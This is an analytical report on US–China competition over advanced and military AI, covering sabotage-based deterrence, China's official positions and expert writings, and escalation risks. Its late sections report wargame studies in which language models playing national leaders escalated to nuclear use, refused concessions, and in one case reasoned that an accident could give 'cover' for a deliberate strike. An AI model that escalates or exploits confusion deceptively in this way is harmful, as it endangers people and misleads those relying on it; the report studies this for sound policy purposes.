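Nuclear deterrence protects a fairly clear line, because everyone would know if a missile had destroyed a city, but AI research becomes automated gradually. An American company might use AI for 30 per cent of its research one year and 60 per cent the next, and China would have to decide which figure justified an attack. Neither government seems to have announced such a line. Hendrycks and his co-authors want talks to clarify it, but MAIM would then need some of the negotiation it was supposed to replace. MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations has faults, but it gives both sides a specific number.

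China and the United States would also have to find each other's projects. Supporters of MAIM can point out that frontier training takes huge buildings, a lot of electricity and many employees whom a rival could hack or recruit. But nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and a government could spread its chips among many sites and would need fewer as training methods improved. An undetected project would escape the threat of sabotage, and a false report of one could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre.

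The attacks that governments would be most willing to carry out might do the least lasting damage. Engineers can repair a server after a cyberattack and restart training from a saved copy. Bombing a data centre would set a project back further, but it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that deterrence would slow AI but not stop it permanently.

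Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. If the United States protected its data centres so well that hackers could not damage them, China could disable them only with missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* describes as very unstable. That would give China a reason to attack before the protection was finished. Yet American companies need strong security to keep Chinese spies from stealing their models. It would be strange for Washington to ask them to keep thieves out but leave a way in for saboteurs, even if engineers could do both.

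Critics also accuse Hendrycks and his co-authors of encouraging attacks. They reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments already have the means and motives to sabotage rival projects, and that describing this is no more a call to attack than Cold War writing on deterrence was a call for nuclear war. They believe a carefully maintained system could prevent both dangerous projects and escalation. The reply is a fair defense of their intentions, but it does not show that the system would be stable. Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and according to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider it most likely.

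### Whether a government would give up the advantage

MIRI's treaty and MAIM can work only if governments would rather do without superintelligence than race for it. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Since then, Hegseth's memorandum and Trump's rejection of global control of AI have not been encouraging.

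Some companies have shown a little more restraint. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost", and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks when it is worried, but MIRI is asking for a pause that lasts decades.

The United States has also given up military advantages before. Patell and Guest note that it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. But it did so when it could not expect to escape retaliation. A president who believed that superintelligence would remove that danger would be much more tempted to seek an advantage.

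Patell and Guest therefore consider a less demanding option: the United States keeps developing AI but convinces its rivals that it would not use the results to threaten their survival. China would have reason to attack first only if it believed that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to gain one, and that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. To illustrate, suppose Chinese leaders gave each a probability of 50 per cent, assuming the ones before it held. The combined chance would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If American reassurance lowered the last probability to 20 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war even if China only partly trusted the United States.

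Even partial trust would be hard to earn. A promise that requires little sacrifice today could require a great deal once the United States had overwhelming power, and the next president might have different aims. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China if they benefited from it. Hendrycks and a later co-author, whom Patell and Guest quote, think states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

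Washington also could not easily reassure Beijing by saying that private companies build the most capable models. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman skill at the board game Go. The Pentagon's demand that suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models has probably not changed that view.

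### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Several Chinese companies say they want to build very powerful AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. The state has shown interest too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing has a state-backed research institute with the same term in its name. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so the Politburo's statement does not prove that it wanted AI to match or surpass people.

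China's actions are better evidence, and most of them do not look like a race to superintelligence. The government left AGI out of its main AI plan, and in 2026 it held up imports of advanced Nvidia chips while promoting Chinese ones. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would probably have allowed the imports. The best counterargument is that China may be preparing for a longer race, in which independence from American suppliers matters more than a year's delay. Secret projects could also exist, though a large one would need many of the chips China lacks.

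On the public evidence, China's leaders want powerful AI and an industry that can build it, but they do not seem to be making superintelligence their overriding goal. If they changed their minds, they could build a faster programme on what their companies already have, and an American attempt to win outright might prompt them to do so.

If China is not racing to build superintelligence, the American argument for haste is weaker, but a treaty is not necessarily easier to reach. Chinese leaders who regard superintelligence as a distant or Western idea have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centres to prevent it, or to risk a war by sabotaging an American project. MAIM would then fail to restrain the United States, because only a government that believes in the danger would threaten sabotage.

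## What China's government and strategists say they want

China's government has published papers on military AI for about a decade. In them, it calls for human control of weapons and opposes American limits on technology. Chinese officers, engineers and academics are often more candid, especially when they write for one another.

### The official papers

In April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed 26 states that supported a ban, and China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among them. But Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports that the delegation wanted to ban only the weapons' use, which would leave China free to develop and build them. On the day of the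 announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed with a broader statement, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). It asked countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and called for people to be able to suspend AI weapons at any time. The ministry repeated the appeal about military advantage in a submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). Only a country that is already ahead could come close to an absolute advantage, so the appeal would not restrict a country trying to catch up or to gain an ordinary advantage.

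China's best-known proposals on AI hardly mention armed forces. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has one sentence on them, which calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude". The thirteen points of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) cover matters such as data, energy and technical standards, but not military AI.

China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on the day the plan came out. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Iran, Vietnam and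 three others joined two weeks later. The aims listed in China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) are cooperation and safe, fair development. They don't mention weapons, so the organisation seems unlikely to restrain either country's armed forces.

The Chinese government's fullest recent statement is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). In it, the government says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and in the same sentence commits to modernising its forces with AI in line with "global military revolution trends". Since the United States sets many of those trends, following them is hard to distinguish from keeping up with a rival.

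### How little the 2018 definition would ban

In an April 2018 working paper, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It repeated them in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), this time to describe an "unacceptable" weapon, and suggested a treaty banning systems with "all of the five characteristics".

Suppose a drone circles over a town for an hour, picks out people it classifies as soldiers, and kills them without a human approving the strikes. Its operators can recall it, and its software does not change in flight. The table shows which of the five conditions this drone and an ordinary landmine meet.

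| Condition | Drone that hunts soldiers | Landmine |
|---|---|---|
| Carries enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Works without human intervention or control throughout its task | Yes | Yes |
| Cannot be stopped once started | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | Yes |
| Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No | No |

The drone is close to what most campaigners mean by a killer robot, but it fails three of the five conditions, and a weapon must meet all five to be banned. It would still fall outside the ban without its recall signal. A landmine also falls outside the ban because it does not learn. The ban would cover only weapons that their own army could not stop, that might kill that army's soldiers, and that kept acquiring new abilities, and generals seem unlikely to order such weapons.

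The PLA uses a much wider definition for its own purposes. Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, a definition that would clearly include the drone.

China's 2022 proposal is stricter about the weapons it would allow. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link, which American policy does not clearly prohibit. But China would let each country choose its own measures for these weapons, so each military would enforce the requirements on itself. China also warned that general bans could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities".

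### What Chinese experts worry about

Chinese-language journals are a useful check on the official papers because their contributors write mostly for colleagues, not foreign governments. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, examined 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and people in China's defence industry wrote another 16.

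Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought the new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms racing and make escalation harder to control. Some feared that commanders would lose control of AI systems or rely on them too much. One warned against using AI in nuclear command or early warning, because nobody could adequately explain how it reached its conclusions. Others expected enemies to corrupt the data the PLA uses to train its systems.

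The PLA's political role is a reason to take the fear of losing control seriously. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and Kania points out that its leaders prefer centralised command and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. Weapons that make their own decisions fit poorly with that style of command.

The authors were also worried about the United States, which most of them thought was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, although Bresnick suspects that this overstates the gap. Their doubts about the PLA were often quite practical:

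- Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military keeps some of its data on paper, so other units cannot use it to train their systems.
- The PLA has little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a real war.
- Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones, and several authors singled out the difficulty of sensing ships at sea or anything underwater.
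- Military radio links struggle to carry the video that drones produce.

The complaint about underwater sensors fits the PLA's many requests for software to recognise submarines. It also suggests that some of those requests reflect a weakness the PLA is trying to fix rather than a capability it already has.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, published in *International Affairs* in 2025, covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022. The articles mention the United States more often than all other countries combined. Many of the writers were alarmed when AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that year that if China fell behind in intelligentization, "we may never catch up, because war may not give you time".

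A few authors urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that AI might bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". But the great majority wanted China to adopt AI urgently, and the writers Bresnick studied also favoured building the systems whose risks they described. In these journals, the fear of falling behind usually outweighs the fear of losing control. Hegseth set much the same priority in his memorandum.

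Both studies probably make the PLA look less ready than it is today. They use the same database and stop at the end of 2022, before Chinese companies had produced models close to the American ones. Bresnick also treats recommendations for improvement as signs of a present weakness, since openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer who makes sensors may recommend better ones even if the PLA's existing sensors are adequate. Censorship could have the opposite effect, making the PLA look more ready than it is by removing the harshest criticism.

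In a more recent paper written in English, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Qi considers their competition worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favour, not merely to protect themselves. This is much franker than the white paper. Qi notes China's statements that it does not seek an AI arms race, but adds that neither side is willing "to appear weak".

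Qi's main practical proposal is a hotline that officials would use to establish whether an apparent AI failure was real, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. A message would give the time, the sector affected, any signs of deception, how sure the sender was about who was responsible, and what the sender had done to contain the problem. American supporters of limited agreements want something very similar. Qi also thinks the two countries might one day share some testing practices.

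### Why Beijing resists American-style transparency

In its white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most, and that each country should decide for itself what else to reveal. It cites China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example of such openness. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* notes that this was Beijing's first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its arsenal became public. Yet the white paper gives no number of warheads, although Americans who ask China for transparency usually want to know how many weapons it has and what it plans to build. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detail was never likely.

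Secrecy protects a small arsenal more than a large one. In early 2025 China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads, and the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of either force, the United States would still have 370 warheads, while China would have 60, and American missile defences might stop some of those. The calculation is crude, but it shows why Chinese planners dislike anything that could help an enemy find their missiles, including inspections, because an inspector who counts launchers also learns where they are.

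Qi warns that better AI surveillance could tempt the stronger country to destroy its rival's nuclear forces, while the weaker one might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. American progress in AI therefore gives China another reason for secrecy, just when the United States wants to know more about Chinese AI.

The same imbalance explains much of China's attitude to nuclear talks. In the white paper, the government calls on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first. Other nuclear powers would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", a very vague condition. The government also complains that "a certain country", meaning the United States, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. China held one round of arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but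 suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

American critics reasonably reply that a stated intention cannot be checked and can change quickly. China says it keeps its arsenal at the "minimum level" that its security requires, yet the Pentagon's estimates of that arsenal roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024. As China builds more warheads, it becomes harder for it to justify secrecy by pointing to its weakness.

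China does accept inspectors in some circumstances. By its own count, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other country. That treaty applies the same rules to everyone and bans the weapons outright, so inspections do not reveal how Chinese forces compare with American ones. Inspections of military AI could reveal this, and might expose the weaknesses that PLA authors complain about. Beijing would probably accept common rules on testing or on conduct at sea more readily than a count of its systems.

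### Why China links AI rules to chips

Complaints about access to technology appear in nearly all these papers. In 2021 China wanted countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. In 2023 it opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The white paper attacks the "small yard with high fences", a version of the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few important technologies. The 2021 complaint came ten months before the American chip controls of October 2022, though Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei.

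China sees limits on military AI and US restrictions on chip exports as linked. If it promised restraint while the United States kept the best chips from it, the promise could leave it permanently behind. Its complaint about the chip restrictions also appeals to developing countries, which have votes at the United Nations and many of which fear being shut out of AI.

The argument has two weak points. China describes the technology it wants as peaceful, but McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware. China also has its own export controls. The government praises them in the white paper, and in 2025 it used controls on rare-earth minerals to pressure the United States. It evidently accepts that a country may withhold technology for security reasons, but objects to being the target.

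In principle, the link could allow a bargain in which Washington relaxed its chip controls and Beijing accepted limits it could not easily evade. Events in 2026 make this look less promising. Washington approved large sales of H200 chips and, as far as is publicly known, asked for no restraint on military AI in return. Beijing then held up most of the deliveries, so it may now be less willing to accept limits in exchange for chips.

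### Fear of losing, or a way to slow the leader

China may sincerely want restraint because it fears a race it might lose, or it may talk about restraint to slow the United States down. Dodge and Hochberg take the second view, and Kania gives it some support. She writes that the PLA has traditionally treated international law as a weapon for restricting an opponent while keeping its own freedom. She also suggests that China may have made its 2018 announcement to pressure democracies, whose voters care more about killer robots.

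| Subject | If China fears losing | If China wants to slow the leader | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts tell one another | They share the fears in the official papers | They are confident, or discuss how to exploit American restraint | They often express fear, both of accidents and of American superiority |
| Limits on the PLA's weapons | China proposes limits that cost both sides something | China proposes limits that cost the PLA nothing | The 2018 definition spares almost every weapon |
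| Crisis communication | China wants it, because it lowers the risk of war | China shows little interest, because it does not slow American AI | China ignored a call in 2023 but agreed to an incident channel in 2026 |
| American chips | China may prefer independence to a supply that Washington can cut off | China buys all it can in order to catch up | China held up the H200s |

The journal articles are the best evidence that the fear is real, since they weren't written to persuade American readers. The 2018 definition is the best evidence that China did not badly want mutual limits, since a government that did could have proposed a definition that would affect an actual weapon. But the United States and Russia were rejecting any ban at the time, so China had little reason to bind itself first.

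The record on crisis communication is mixed. China agreed to the 2024 nuclear statement and the 2026 incident channel, which fits the first reading, but neither has required it to give up anything important. The thousands of PLA procurement requests do not help decide the question, because a country would build AI weapons just as actively whether it feared losing or hoped to win.

The two motives can also exist together. A weaker country that fears a stronger one has good reason to slow it down, and Chinese leaders may not distinguish between the two aims. The fear is probably real, and Beijing has probably still worded its proposals to restrict the PLA as little as possible. Whichever motive is stronger, China will probably lose interest in warning against "absolute military advantage" as its own AI catches up. Its fear of accidents will probably last longer, because an accident is dangerous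 whoever is ahead.

The United States has not offered to limit both armed drone swarms, where Chinese industry is strong, and AI that locates nuclear missiles, where China has more to fear. Such an offer would be a harder test of China's intentions. If China wanted mutual restraint, it would have reason to consider both limits. If it only wanted to slow the United States, it would accept the limit on locating missiles and find reasons to object to the one on drones.

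## Whether AI makes a US–China crisis more likely to escalate

Chinese and American writers both fear that AI could turn a crisis between their countries into a war that neither government wants. No war has started that way, so the evidence comes from older automated systems, a few recent incidents, and experiments with people and language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it is too early to judge empirically and finds logical arguments on both sides.

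AI could make a crisis more dangerous in five main ways, each of which depends on several things being true.

| Mechanism | How it could cause escalation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | Leaders act before they can check what is happening | AI speeds up the decisions that matter, and leaders respond by acting sooner |
| Over-trust in machine advice | An officer acts on a false warning or a wrong target | The software is wrong and nobody catches the error in time |
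| Automated systems reacting to each other | Machines on both sides keep returning fire | Both governments let machines fire without approval |
| Doubt over intent | One side mistakes a malfunction for an attack | It does not believe the other side's explanation, and thinks waiting is too risky |
| Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent | A government uses its nuclear weapons, or puts them on a hair trigger, before it loses them | It believes AI can find most of them, whether or not that is so |

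All five dangers are older than AI, so the question is whether AI makes them more likely.

### Language models as leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Companies have since replaced those models, but the experiment started a line of research that has produced more alarming numbers.

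In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved.

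At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's cities. The only game without nuclear use was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
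|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing.

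Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Time pressure may not explain the whole difference, because the games with deadlines also had more desperate plots. In one, the model was told that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Payne accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the plots.

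The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities had little effect on the score until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model could win by destroying its opponent. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would cost the country its allies or its status. Real leaders don't earn points for a nuclear strike, so the 95 per cent figure is very weak evidence of how often they would use nuclear weapons.

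Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about the models, not about people. They suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and officials keep their doubts private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn from an unusually warlike sample. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

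In an earlier study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. This matters if it is still true of newer models, because officers may ask them for advice even if no government would let them command.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing models as advisers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, recommended an action from a fixed list. The researchers varied which country the model advised and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

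In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Each recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is higher partly because it counts whole games rather than single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and plots, and from each model's reactions to its opponent.

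The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for an officer than their average aggressiveness. All five answers to the same crisis question matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so their results cannot show whether the models are more or less cautious than people.

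The language of a prompt can change a model's advice about using nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models played the only country with nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Two governments could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same crisis if they asked in different languages.

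### Whether officers trust machines too much

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine, or that a military confident in its software might not keep an officer at that post.

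Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its good advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city-dwellers in China and Russia. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-trust it, while those who knew a lot judged it more accurately.

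In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

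Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public switched to the wrong answer when the AI gave wrong advice that they could have checked for themselves. Cadets paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than to whether it was a machine. This is encouraging evidence that training helps, although the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds and had volunteered for the study.

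The experiment may understate the danger. Participants made a judgement before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting system may show its suggestion before an officer has formed a view. Nobody's life was at stake, and the cadets had little experience of command. There seems to be no comparable public study of PLA officers. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army could order its staff to trust software more than is warranted, which would cause the same mistakes even if the officers themselves were unbiased. PLA leaders may be especially tempted to do this because they distrust their officers' judgement.

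Rejecting good advice from an AI can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. In their experiment, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed bad advice. But this count seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right, so it probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI.

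The closest known case of over-trust in AI during a dispute involving China is a false report about a Chinese ship, which an analyst wrote with a language model in the spring of 2026. This is one incident, known from press reports, but it involved real weapons and an actual rival.

Horowitz expects over-trust to be worst when a technology is new and people expect too much of it. Users may then become too suspicious, until experience teaches them how much to trust it. If he is right, Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release could keep American officers permanently in that dangerous early stage.

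### Speed, and machines that react to each other

AI has made some military work faster. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that had once taken hours or days.

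Faster targeting does not by itself force a president to decide faster. If a Chinese missile sank an American ship, the president could still wait a day before responding. The president would have to hurry only if waiting meant losing the war or the ability to give orders. Horowitz describes how fear of rapid defeat could lead governments to launch nuclear weapons as soon as they detect an attack, or to let local commanders launch them. He also says this may not happen, because nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war.

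Automated systems could also trigger each other, as trading programs do in a "flash crash". One such crash in 2010 wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

Whether an exchange of fire between drones grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If each shot by either side's drones draws 0.8 shots in return on average, the exchange dies out after about five shots in total. If each shot draws 1.2 in return, the tenth round of replies is about six times as large as the first shot, and the exchange keeps growing until the drones run out of ammunition or somebody stops them. A small change in software could move the average above or below 1, and neither military could test how the two systems interact beforehand because it does not have the other's code.

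Interactions between autonomous weapons could plausibly escalate a crisis, but both governments would first have to let large numbers of these weapons fire at each other without human approval. The evidence for this kind of escalation is mostly analogy. There seems to be no public test of how American and Chinese autonomous weapons would interact, and the stock market is a poor substitute because trading programs are built to react to one another all day.

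A single malfunction could be dangerous even without a chain reaction, if the other side took it for an attack. In Payne's games, a nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating further than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. The models could have explained the accidents to their opponents, but some treated the confusion as an advantage. One reasoned that an accident could "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. People may behave better, but a government that can imagine such a trick has reason to doubt the other side's apology even when the accident was real.

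### How AI could calm a crisis

Drones put fewer people at risk, which may make it easier for a government to hold back from retaliating. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Real events fit this result. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

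However, governments may also send drones to places where they would not risk a crew. If drones made dangerous encounters three times as common but each encounter half as likely to escalate, the total risk would rise by half. No one knows which effect would be larger around Taiwan. Each case also involved only one aircraft, and a government might react quite differently to losing 200 drones in an afternoon.

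AI could also give leaders more time and better information. Horowitz argues that a president would have a few more minutes to think if software recognised a missile launch that much sooner. Better analysis of satellite images might show that a suspicious troop movement was only an exercise. These benefits depend on the software being reliable in a crisis, when the other side may be trying to deceive it.

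People make mistakes when they are tired, angry or afraid, and machines do not have these weaknesses. A little evidence suggests that a model can also be patient. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's games, neither side did more than hint at using nuclear weapons during the 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. But the same model used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, so a calm result in one test is weak evidence of how a model would behave in another.

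Horowitz's strongest argument on this side is that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have good reason to reject unreliable automation. The argument should hold best for nuclear weapons. It is less reassuring for ordinary military software, given Hegseth's orders to move faster.

### AI in nuclear command

Armed forces automated parts of nuclear command long before modern AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists early-warning systems, the rapid retargeting of missiles, and rockets that can transmit launch codes to missile silos. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the general staff, it would give lower-level officers the authority to launch and send out the launch order by rocket. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever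 fully in service.

Early warning is hard for modern AI because there are no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Engineers would have to train the software on simulations, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. False alarms are also hardest to dismiss in a crisis, when they are most dangerous. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If the chance rises to one in 100 during a crisis over Taiwan, 99 per cent are real, and an officer would be right to take the alarm seriously. But jamming and unusual military movements during the crisis could also make false alarms more common. If they rose to one day in 100, only about half of alarms would be real, and the officer might not know that the system had become less reliable.

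Even strong supporters of military AI have been wary of using it in nuclear command and control. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said in 2019 that this was the one area that gave him pause. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. China and the United States have since affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

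A government might still automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine that launches automatically removes the chance to back out. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* by asking members of the British public and Parliament about a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. According to Payne's summary, they found that automated weapons may make threats more credible "precisely because they reduce human control".

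Schwartz and Horowitz fear that an aggressor could use an automatic launch system to seize territory. China, for example, might announce that its missiles would launch automatically if American forces attacked its invasion fleet. But survey answers are weak evidence of what a president would do. For the threat to work, Washington would have to believe that the system existed and that nobody in Beijing could switch it off, and the Communist Party is very unlikely to give up that much control.

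Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons are a more immediate concern. Russia says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, although experts disagree about how close it is to service. The United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz notes that such vehicles could reassure a country with few weapons, because they can stay hidden at sea or in the air longer than crewed ones. They could also have an accident with nobody aboard to stop it.

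### Whether AI could find submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to strike back after a nuclear attack, called a second-strike capability. Submarines and missiles on trucks provide it because they are hard to find. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis could expose both. Drones might follow missile trucks while software combined drone and satellite images. At sea, sensors in narrow passages could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. The US Navy has tried to train AI to track submarines better than people can, and the PLA has asked companies for software to recognise submarines.

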